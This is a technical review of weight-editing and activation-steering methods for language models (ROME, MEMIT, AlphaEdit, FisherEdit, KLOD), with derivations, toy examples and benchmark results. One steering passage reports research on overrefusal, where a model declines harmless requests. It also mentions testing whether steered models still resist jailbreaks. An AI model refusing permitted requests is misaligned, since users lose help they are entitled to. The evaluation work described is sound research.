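# Minimal-norm versus causally targeted interventions in model editing and steering

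## What it means to edit or steer a language model, and what counts as a side effect

Weight editing and activation steering are two ways to change a language model's behavior after training. Developers use them because retraining a large model is expensive and the change they want is often small, such as correcting one outdated fact or reducing the model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. Weight editing changes some of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so that the model gives a new answer, usually to a factual question. Activation steering leaves the weights as they are and changes the model's activations, the intermediate results it computes while processing text.

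Many different changes to a language model can produce the same new output, and researchers disagree about how to choose among them. One school makes the smallest change that works, by some stated measure of size (a minimal-norm intervention). Another looks for the component or value that the model uses to produce the output, and changes only that (a causally targeted intervention). Both try to leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. Comparing them requires some understanding of what happens inside the model and a careful definition of a side effect.

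### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream for each token position. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it to the stream, so the vector equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because layers use it to pass information to later layers and it does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

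Each layer is either an attention layer, which moves information from one token position to another, or an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. In an MLP layer, a first matrix and a simple non-linear function turn the residual-stream vector into a longer vector of neuron activations, and an output matrix W turns those into the vector that the layer adds to the stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat W as a memory in which the input vector k is a key and the output vector Wk is its value. On their account, at the last token of the name "Space Needle", the key in a middle layer identifies the subject, and the value carries what the model has memorised about it, including that it stands in Seattle.

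An earlier paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), had proposed a finer division, with one key and one value for every neuron. In Meng and colleagues' version the key is the whole vector of neuron activations, and methods built on theirs use the word in that sense. (Attention layers have keys and values of their own, which are unrelated.)

### Changing weights, changing activations

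If an MLP layer is a memory, editing a fact means giving an old key a new value. Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), first finds a value vector that would make the model produce the new answer, then changes the matrix W so that the subject's key returns that vector. The change is permanent and every later text passes through the new matrix, including texts unrelated to the subject, so a key that overlaps with the edited one may return a somewhat different value than before.

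Steering acts on the stream directly. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the operation as

h′ = h + α n v

where h is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer, v is a direction of length 1, n is a constant that makes strengths comparable across layers, and α is the strength. The fixed direction v is the steering vector. A common recipe for it is to run the model on prompts that express a behaviour and on prompts that suppress it, and to subtract one average activation from the other. The same vector need not have the same effect everywhere. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the result depends on the hidden state that the vector joins and on what the remaining layers do with the sum.

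The norm of a change is its size. For a vector, the usual norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Other norms can rank the same changes differently, so "the smallest change" is only defined once a norm is chosen. Of the two changes (0.6, 0.6) and (0.8, 0), the second has the smaller Euclidean length, 0.80 against 0.85, but the first is smaller if size means the largest single entry. Meng and colleagues include a method that limits the largest entry in their comparisons. This method, constrained fine-tuning, trains the model further on the new fact while capping how far any one weight may move.

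### Efficacy, generalisation and specificity

The running example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is an edit that changes the president of the United States from Biden to Trump. Efficacy is how often the intervention produces the requested behaviour, which in this example is completing "The president of the United States is" with the new name. Generalisation is how far the change carries over to rewordings and other question formats, such as "Who is the American head of state?" Specificity is how far the intervention preserves behaviour that should not change. After this edit, the model should still give Washington, D.C. as the capital, the dollar as the currency, and the same president of France as before. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with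 Selective Knowledge Suppression*, measure the same three things but call them reliability, generality and locality.

Benchmarks score edits differently, which affects how to read their results. On CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts that Meng and colleagues compiled, an edit counts as effective if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. On zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark, the new answer must be the model's top choice. Jung and colleagues score locality by comparing the edited model's answer with the answer it gave before the edit, so an unedited model scores 100%, and changing a wrong answer to a correct one lowers the score.

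One of Meng and colleagues' examples illustrates this last rule. They edited GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to give medicine as the physicist Pierre Curie's field. Two of the competing methods also changed the model's answer for Robert Millikan, another physicist, to medicine. ROME left the answer for Millikan as astronomy, the same wrong answer the unedited model gave, and Meng and colleagues rightly count this as a success for specificity.

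The choice of control questions can matter even more than the scoring rule. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy on zsRE's unrelated facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%. CounterFact instead tests nearby subjects, for which the old answer is still correct after the edit. The same method lowered the CounterFact score from 78.1% to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues conclude that zsRE detects damage poorly, because its control questions come from a huge space of possible facts and the harm falls mostly on nearby subjects.

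Steering targets behaviours instead of facts. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, define efficacy as whether the intervention alters the target property and specificity as whether it alters only that property. One case they study is overrefusal, where a model declines harmless requests such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering is effective if the model starts to answer these. They then check specificity at increasing levels of difficulty: whether the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities, whether it still refuses harmful requests, and whether it still refuses them when the user adds a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the safeguards. Ong and colleagues test more behaviours in less depth. They have a second language model score each steered text from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours, then fit a line to measure how fast each score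 changes as the steering gets stronger.

### Implied change and collateral change

Applying the definition of specificity above requires deciding which behaviour should stay the same. If an edit changes the president from Biden to Trump, the first lady should also change from Jill Biden to Melania Trump. The request doesn't mention the first lady, but a model that updated only the president would contradict itself. The change of first lady is an implied change, which a good edit should produce. A change to the capital city would be a collateral change, because the request neither states nor implies it.

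Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, made this distinction testable. They define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts that the model must add, modify or delete to match the world after the edit. The set can be large or small. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome, among much else, whereas giving the musician Prince an extra sibling changes rather little. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, looks at facts within two steps of the edit and applies six criteria. In the Prince example, four of these check that changes happen:

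- the new sibling should also have Prince as a sibling;
- the professions of Prince's siblings should now include the newcomer's;
- a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should get the new answer;
- so should a question about "Prince Roger Nelson".

The remaining two check that the edit leaves other facts unchanged. Tyka Nelson should still be his sibling, and his mother should still be the same person. Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods often changed the requested fact without changing the facts that follow from it.

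The terms in this area are easy to confuse. Cohen and colleagues use "ripple effect" for something the model should show after an edit. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses it for damage to other facts, damage that editing should eliminate completely. Huang and colleagues distinguish positive from negative ripples and measure a rate for each. The positive rate is the share of implied facts that the edited model gets right. The negative rate is the share of facts meant to stay unchanged that the model got right before the edit and wrong after it. A survey, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), classifies the first-lady question under another term, "portability".

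Even with clear definitions, what counts as a side effect is sometimes a matter of judgement. Cohen and colleagues say that a new team for the footballer Lionel Messi "might" also change his country of residence, depending on facts that the edit does not mention. Huang and colleagues had to include an "ambiguous" label when they audited their own lists of implied and protected facts. They also point out that, however the facts are labelled, two edited models can agree on every fact in a test set and differ on one outside it, so a clean score applies only to the facts tested.

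The line between intended changes and side effects is harder to draw for steering than for editing facts. Ong and colleagues count every change in a behaviour other than the steered one as a side effect. Yet about 64% of the variation they measured follows a single trade-off between elaboration and terseness, in which initiative and depth of explanation rise together while concision falls. Someone who steers a model towards thoroughness has arguably asked for longer explanations. When editing facts, we can usually use logic and the public record to decide whether the request implied a given change. We have no comparable standard for behaviours, so a count of side effects in steering probably includes some changes that the request implied.

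### Size and target are separate choices

The size of an intervention is how far it moves the model's internal numbers, and the target is which numbers it moves. In the steering formula, α sets the size, while the direction v and the choice of layer set the target. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests size and target with separate controls. One scales the steering vector to the size of the activation change that a correct prompt makes. Another inserts the activation that the correct prompt produces.

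Choosing a target requires evidence about what the model uses, and activation patching is the standard way to get it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation replacing that component's own. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

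An intervention can be small, targeted, both or neither. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on a new fact is neither, because nothing limits the size of the change or directs it at the subject's key. Constrained fine-tuning limits only the size. Overwriting the entire output of a component identified by patching is targeted but may be large. ROME is meant to be both, since Meng and colleagues chose its location by a causal test and then looked for the least disruptive change to W there.

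In their CounterFact tests on GPT-2 XL, all three editing methods made the new answer more probable than the old one in at least 99% of cases, but they differed on rewordings and nearby subjects. Capping the weight changes in fine-tuning raised its score on nearby subjects from 40.4% to 70.3% but lowered its success on rewordings from 87.9% to 48.7%. ROME, whose edits are both small and targeted, scored 75.4% on nearby subjects and 96.4% on rewordings. These are good results, but they cannot show whether the small size or the targeting explains them, because ROME differs from fine-tuning in several ways at once.

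### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues use a very small network to show how patching can mislead. The same network also lets us exactly separate an intervention's size from its target. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃. Since h₂ is always 0, the output is x.

The third hidden unit carries the signal. The first also holds a copy of x, but it is causally disconnected because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every input, but setting it to another value would change the output by twice that value. Makelov and colleagues present evidence of such dormant pathways in real language models.

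Suppose the input is 1 and the goal is to raise the output from 1 to 2 by changing the hidden values. (This comparison and the second output below go beyond the original paper.) A change (d₁, d₂, d₃) works if 2d₂ + d₃ = 1. The shortest such change points along the output weights (0, 2, 1), because the output rises fastest per unit of length in that direction. This change is (0, 0.4, 0.2), with length √0.2, or about 0.447. The second unit, which ordinary inputs never activate, accounts for 80% of the squared length (0.16 out of 0.2).

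A targeted change does not alter the dormant unit and moves the one that carries the signal. It has to be (0, 0, 1), which has length 1, more than twice the length of the minimal-norm change.

The gap arises because the minimal-norm calculation uses only the weights going out of the hidden layer, not the weights coming in, which determine each unit's normal activation. If the dormant unit's outgoing weight were 0 instead of 2, the smallest change and the targeted change would be the same vector. If that weight is c, the dormant unit receives c²/(1 + c²) of the smallest change's squared length. This share is 1/2 when c is 1 and approaches 1 as c grows.

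With one output there are no side effects to compare, so we add a second output that reads a single hidden unit. The table also includes a patch that Makelov and colleagues analyse. It copies the activation from a run with input 2, but only along the direction halfway between the first and second units.

| Change to (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Length | Effect on y | Effect on a second output that reads h₂ | Effect on a second output that reads h₃ |
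|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest: (0, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.447 | +1 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Targeted: (0, 0, 1) | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Halfway patch: (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.707 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |

If the second output depends on the dormant unit, the smallest change disturbs that output but the targeted change does not. The output was 0 for every ordinary input, so the disturbance seems clearly to be a side effect.

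If the second output reads the third unit, the targeted change moves it by 1 and the smallest change moves it by only 0.2. Which is better depends on what the outputs represent. If y is the president and the second output is the first lady, the second output should change too, and the smallest change moves it only a fifth of the way. But if the second output is the capital, which happens to share a unit with the president, it should stay the same, and the targeted change does five times as much damage. Whether the second output should change depends on the meaning of the request and can't be determined from the network's weights.

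Makelov and colleagues caution that the hidden layer in their example can be rotated without changing the function the network computes. Rotating it means describing the same activations with new axes and adjusting the weights to match. If one of the new axes is the halfway direction between h₁ and h₂, the unit on that axis carries the signal, and the other two new units are a disconnected one and a dormant one. The old third unit, which used to carry the signal, becomes a mixture of the disconnected and dormant units. Under this new description, the targeted intervention is the halfway patch in the last row of the table. The smallest change is the same vector as before, because rotation preserves length.

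In real models, they argue, the roles are less arbitrary. Undoing the distinction there would require a rotation that mixes the activations of different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream, and there is much evidence that different components do different jobs. They acknowledge that this assumes components are meaningful boundaries for an explanation. Within the residual stream, however, the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason in advance to target a single coordinate over any other direction, and a targeted intervention has to find its direction by experiment.

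Rescaling changes which edit the minimal-norm rule selects, though rotation does not. If the third unit stores x/10 and has an outgoing weight of 10, the network still computes the same function, but the smallest change now puts 96% of its squared length on the unit that carries the signal.

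## The case for the smallest change to the weights

The best argument for small edits is that they are less likely to damage the model's other behavior. The output matrix W of an MLP layer maps a key k to a value Wk. Adding a matrix Δ to W changes the value for any other key k′ by Δk′. If Δk′ is zero at every token of a text, the later layers receive the same inputs as before, so the model's output for that text does not change. If Δk′ is small, the output usually changes little.

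This argument doesn't depend on a theory of what the keys mean or how the model uses the values, and nobody has a complete theory of either. A developer can compute Δk′ on as many texts as they like, without first deciding which behaviours the edit might harm.

An edit needs a Δ that makes the required change at one key and disturbs the other keys as little as possible. If we measure disturbance as total squared change, this is a least-squares problem, and its exact solution is the ROME update.

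### Deriving the ROME update

Meng and colleagues assume that training left W as the best possible memory for a set of stored keys. Let the columns of a matrix K be those keys and the columns of V be their values. W is the best memory if it minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖², which requires

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

The edited matrix W′ = W + Δ should have the lowest possible error on the same stored pairs while satisfying one new condition, W′k = v. Because W already minimises the error, any change Δ raises it by exactly ‖ΔK‖², the total squared change in the stored values. The edit with the lowest error is therefore the one that disturbs the stored values least. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) accordingly call ROME a "minimum-disturbance" update in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*.

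To solve the problem, attach a vector of multipliers Λ to the condition and minimise

½‖W′K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W′k − v).

Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the equation for the original W leaves ΔKKᵀ = Λkᵀ. With C = KKᵀ, this means that Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The condition Δk = v − Wk then determines Λ, and the update is

Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

C is the second-moment matrix of the keys. It can be either the sum or the average of kkᵀ over the stored keys, since any constant factor cancels. Its large entries show which parts of the key space ordinary text uses most. The stored keys aren't known, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

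The formula also gives the effect on every other key k′, whose value moves by (v − Wk) multiplied by the fraction (kᵀC⁻¹k′)/(kᵀC⁻¹k), which is 1 for the edited key itself. This fraction should be 0 for an unrelated subject and close to 1 for the same subject in another language, because a fact edited into a model in English should also appear in its Hindi answers. Verma and colleagues measured the fraction for translated prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. It peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 at every layer for Hindi and Urdu. The formula doesn't distinguish a translation from an unrelated neighbour, since both are keys that overlap with the edited key to some degree. Minimising disturbance therefore protects neighbours but doesn't extend the edit to other prompts where it should apply.

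### Only the last step is minimal

The derivation takes v as given. Meng and colleagues first find v by replacing the layer's output at the last token of the subject's name with a trial vector, then adjusting that vector by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer after various random opening texts. A second term in the optimisation keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the edit does not change what kind of thing the subject is. They also choose the layer in advance, using a test called causal tracing.

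ROME finds the smallest change to the matrix that makes it return one particular vector v for the key k, but it doesn't look for the v nearest to the old value, Wk. That distance matters because the disturbance from the finished update equals ‖v − Wk‖²/(kᵀC⁻¹k), so doubling the distance quadruples the disturbance. Some other vector might have produced the same answer with less disturbance.

### Which change is smallest depends on the measure

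Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and C = diag(4, 1), so the average square over ordinary text is 4 for the first key entry and 1 for the second. The edit must raise the output for the key k = (1, 1) by 1. An update (δ₁, δ₂) does this if δ₁ + δ₂ = 1. Its disturbance, the average squared change in output over ordinary text, is 4δ₁² + δ₂².

| Update | Length | Disturbance | Change for key (1, 0) | Change for key (0, 1) |
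|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest: (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ROME: (0.2, 0.8) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

ROME's update follows from C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25. It is about 17% longer than the shortest update but causes 36% less disturbance, because it puts most of the change on the input that ordinary text uses less. This reduction is an average. ROME disturbs a text whose key is (0, 1) more than the shortest update does, so the shortest update could do better on a test set made up of unusual subjects.

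A limit on the largest single entry would also select (0.5, 0.5). Constrained fine-tuning uses this kind of limit, so Meng and colleagues' experiments compare two ways of measuring the size of a change on a real model. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, constrained fine-tuning and ROME scored almost the same on nearby subjects (78.6% and 78.9%), but 47.9% and 99.1% on rewordings. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with 50 facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent. As in the GPT-2 XL tests, ROME's targeting may account for some of the difference.

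### Many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method they call MEMIT. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference between the two: ROME imposes the new fact as an exact condition, whereas MEMIT adds the error on the new facts to the error on the old ones and minimises the total. If K₁ holds the new keys, V₁ the new values, and R = V₁ − WK₁ is the change still needed, the MEMIT update is

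Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here C is an average, and λ sets the weight of old memories relative to new ones. For GPT-J, λ is usually set to 15,000, which amounts to assuming that the layer holds 15,000 typical old keys.

For a single fact, the formula reduces to ROME's update multiplied by s/(λ + s), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k. In the two-input example with λ = 1, MEMIT makes 56% of the requested change and causes a disturbance of 0.25. The shortfall is deliberate, because a smaller update does less damage. When Meng and colleagues raised λ on GPT-J, specificity and fluency rose steadily while efficacy and generalisation fell, and the best overall balance was at a λ near 10,000. They also found that with only a few edits, ROME generalises better than MEMIT but is slightly less specific, and they attribute this to ROME's requirement that the requested change be made in full.

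MEMIT limits the size of the edit in two further ways. In GPT-J, it caps the target change to the residual stream at three quarters of the stream vector's length and spreads that change over six layers. The paper cites earlier evidence that edits are more robust when parameters change less. If six layers with similar keys each supply a sixth of the change, the total squared size of the weight updates is 6 × (1/6)², or a sixth of what one layer would need.

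After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on rewordings and 73.7% on nearby subjects, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME scored about 50% on all three, which is what a model would get by guessing between the old answer and the new one. But part of the gap comes from repeated editing, because ROME made its 10,000 edits one after another while MEMIT made them in a single batch.

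### AlphaEdit and exact preservation

Both formulas accept some damage to old memories. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, set out to remove the trade-off altogether. Suppose that the old keys, now written K₀, leave some directions of the key space unused. A projection matrix P keeps only those unused directions, so PK₀ = 0. Multiplying any update by P then gives

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

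Every old key returns exactly its old value, however large Δ is. With nothing left to protect in K₀, Fang and colleagues drop the penalty on old memories. They keep a penalty on the size of ΔP and add one on changes at Kₚ, the keys of earlier edits. The final update is

RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and comes from the size penalty.

AlphaEdit's reported gains over MEMIT are large. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.9% and a specificity of 67.9%, compared with 65.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. However, the unedited model's specificity was 89.5%, so AlphaEdit lowered it by more than 21 points even though it is meant to preserve existing knowledge exactly. Specificity did not fall on zsRE, but zsRE's control questions detect damage poorly.

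The loss on CounterFact does not contradict the theorem, which applies only to keys in K₀. Fang and colleagues build K₀ from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, and the neighbours of an edited subject may have keys unlike any of them. A deeper difficulty is that the old keys typically leave no direction unused. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so only a zero update leaves every old value unchanged. Fang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, and say they treat those below 0.01 as zero. An eigenvalue measures how strongly the old keys use a direction, so this cut-off treats weakly used directions as unused.

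In the two-input example, the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, so exact preservation would rule out the edit. A cut-off of 2 treats the second eigenvalue as zero and permits only the update (0, 1), which has a disturbance of 1. That is less than the shortest update's disturbance (1.25) but more than ROME's (0.8), because ROME takes the disturbance in both directions into account, while the cut-off forbids any change in the first direction and ignores the disturbance in the second.

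### Testing the promise

Liu and colleagues measured how far AlphaEdit falls short of exact preservation. They call this shortfall leakage and define it as ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, the square root of the disturbance that ROME minimises. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily and was often larger than MEMIT's. This is expected because MEMIT's formula penalises leakage and AlphaEdit's does not. Their method, BetaEdit, restores the penalty and also projects updates away from the keys of earlier edits. After 5,000 edits with BetaEdit, the model still gave the new answer as its top choice 89.0% of the time, compared with 0% when they removed the leakage penalty.

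If the projection does not preserve old values exactly, something else must explain AlphaEdit's good scores. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) changed one part of the method at a time on Llama-3-8B. The projection matrix turned out to be almost the identity matrix, since only a few dozen directions exceed the cut-off. Switching the projection off made little difference to efficacy, generalisation or specificity across most of the range of size-penalty weights. Changing the penalty weight while keeping the projection fixed made a great difference. The edited model collapsed at a weight of 0.00001 and recovered on all three scores at a weight of 10.

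They also lowered the cut-off so that the projection removed more directions. This improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalisation. Adding new facts evidently requires directions that also hold old knowledge.

These results weaken AlphaEdit's theory but support the broader case for small changes. When P is nearly the identity, the penalty on ΔP is nearly a penalty on the length of the update, so in practice AlphaEdit's update is close to the shortest one that still makes the edit. This would also help explain the leakage, because the shortest update is chosen without regard to which directions ordinary text uses.

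Both groups propose rival methods, so they have an interest in finding faults in AlphaEdit. But they found compatible faults by different means, and AlphaEdit acknowledges in a footnote the approximation that underlies those faults.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), who have no competing method, ran a third test in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. Using the official code, they closely reproduced the published efficacy, generalisation and specificity at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table gives their CounterFact scores in per cent.

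| Model | Efficacy after 2,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 | Specificity before editing | After 2,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 | 89.5 | 69.0 | 49.5 | 52.9 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 | 83.4 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 62.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 78.1 | 66.1 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 87.1 | 66.5 | 46.7 | 44.9 |

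At 5,000 edits, all four models score close to the 50% expected from guessing on both measures. The recoveries are harder to interpret, because it is not obvious how 5,000 further edits could repair GPT-J. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether its recovery is genuine or an artefact of the evaluation. If it is an artefact, the collapse at 5,000 edits may be partly one too. Their tests of general ability offer firmer evidence of damage. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its performance also fell sharply after about 5,000 edits on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound unsafe.

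Suresh and Hariharan also tested newer model families. AlphaEdit worked well on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, where efficacy was 99.8% and specificity fell by only 4 points. It failed on Google's Gemma-2-2B, where efficacy was 45.3%. They suspect the cause is an extra normalisation step after Gemma's MLP layers, which rescales the change before it reaches the residual stream. AlphaEdit also failed on Microsoft's Phi-3, but that model answered only about 2% of zsRE questions correctly before any editing, so the test set-up may be at fault. The edited models also produced incoherent text, and the researchers could not establish whether the editing or the published code was responsible.

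### How damage builds up over successive edits

All these methods look worse after thousands of edits than after one. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), MEMIT edited GPT-J up to 2,000 times, one edit at a time, and scores on nearby subjects declined continuously. MEMIT also forgot earlier edits, though ROME forgot almost three times as many.

One reason is that the basic formulas treat each edit as the first. Suppose that, after the edit in the two-input example, a second edit has to raise the output for key (0, 1) by 1. ROME's update for this is (0, 1), which also raises the output for the first key, (1, 1), by another 1, so that output has now risen by twice the intended amount. Keeping the first edit unchanged would require the second update to be (−1, 1), which has a disturbance of 5 instead of 1. Each edit protected in this way further restricts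 the updates available for later edits.

A softer protection adds the keys of earlier edits to the matrix that the formula inverts, so that moving them carries a cost. For single edits with MEMIT, the update at step t becomes

Δₜ = rₜkₜᵀ(kₜkₜᵀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜ₋₁kₜ₋₁ᵀ + λC)⁻¹,

where rₜ is the change needed at step t. Liu and colleagues prove that this keeps the total change to the weights smaller than treating each edit separately, provided that the edits do not work against one another. The result helps explain something that had puzzled researchers, which is why protecting past edits also preserves abilities that have nothing to do with them. In one of their tests on Llama-3-8B, efficacy after 2,000 edits was 95.6% with this protection and zero without it. The MMLU score was 59.8 with protection and 10.0 without.

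Making each update smaller worked less well. Liu and colleagues tried doubling MEMIT's λ to 30,000, replacing the keys of past edits with random ones, and keeping only the largest entries of each update. All three slowed the growth of the total change but considerably reduced editing performance. The protection has to apply to the keys that earlier edits used.

Overlap between keys matters for the same reason. Editing methods normally use the key at the last token of the subject's name, which differs from one edit to the next. Liu and colleagues instead used the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is". After 300 protected edits on Llama-3-8B, efficacy was 54.7%, compared with 96.8% when they used the subject's last token. By 2,000 edits the model had collapsed. They expect similar problems when many edits concern the same subject, which CounterFact and zsRE seldom test.

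Protecting past edits also changes the comparison between MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Liu and colleagues gave both methods this protection and made 5,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B. MEMIT then produced the new answer as its top choice 87.1% of the time and AlphaEdit never did. On GPT-J the order reversed, with 74.5% for MEMIT and 95.9% for AlphaEdit, so neither method is reliably the more durable. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, BetaEdit was the only method in the comparison that still worked, at 73.2%. Its specificity was 10.2%, less than half of the unedited model's 21.8%. (These scores are low even before editing because the correct answer has to be the model's top choice.)

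### Measuring size at the output

ROME's measure of disturbance stops at the edited layer. It counts a change in any direction of the value vector equally, although later layers may respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. FisherEdit uses a measure that takes the rest of the model into account. It replaces AlphaEdit's projection with a penalty on each weight,

λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²,

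where Fᵢⱼ is large if the model's predictions are sensitive to that weight. Yang and colleagues estimate it by running the unedited model on 1,000 MMLU questions and averaging the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weight. At a single token, this gradient is the key's jth entry multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to the layer's ith output. So F reflects how heavily text uses an input, as the diagonal of C does, and also how much the output matters. Unlike C, it does not record how the entries of the key vary together.

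The penalty has a direct link to behaviour through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let D(Δ) be the average divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after an edit. With no edit D is zero, and since a divergence can't be negative, its slope there is zero as well. The first term that matters for a small edit is therefore quadratic:

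D(Δ) ≈ ½ uᵀFu,

where u is Δ written out as one long vector and F is the full Fisher information matrix. That matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to compute, so Yang and colleagues keep only the diagonal. This turns the expression into ½ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ², the FisherEdit penalty apart from a constant. The approximation holds for small changes around the original model. Since FisherEdit computes F once and reuses it, the estimate may become less accurate as edits accumulate.

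The refinement helps a little in practice. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, FisherEdit had a specificity of 75.7%. Setting every Fᵢⱼ to the same value, which turns the penalty back into plain length, lowered specificity to 72.2% and barely changed efficacy and generalisation. AlphaEdit's specificity was 73.3% in the same setting. Most of the performance thus comes from limiting the size of the update, and the refined measure of size adds about 3.5 points of specificity. FisherEdit also kept the model's ability to predict ordinary text fairly stable, with perplexity on Wikipedia articles (lower is better) rising from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000.

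The improvement is less impressive on RippleEdits. With Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, FisherEdit's specificity was 42.3%, compared with 33.4% for AlphaEdit and 63.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning inserted fewer of the requested facts (76.1% against 97.3%), which probably explains some of its higher specificity.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) limits the change in output probabilities directly. It fine-tunes a single matrix, with no limit in its objective on how far the weights move. Training stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches a set level, 0.85 in the main tests, and penalises any change in the relative probabilities of the alternatives. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps favouring a higher probability for the new answer, however probable it already is, and doesn't restrict how the other probabilities change. Suppose a model gives Seattle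 a probability of 0.60, Portland 0.30 and Paris 0.10, and the edit is to Paris. KLOD's ideal result gives Paris 0.85, Seattle 0.10 and Portland 0.05, which preserves the two-to-one ratio between Seattle and Portland. Another term in the objective keeps the model's predictions unchanged at earlier tokens in the prompt.

Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B and counted how often the edited model kept its original answer to unrelated prompts. The table compares KLOD with AlphaEdit and with LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning method that trains the same layer with the usual objective.

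| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) | KL divergence on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 4.8 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 10.1 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 1.1 |

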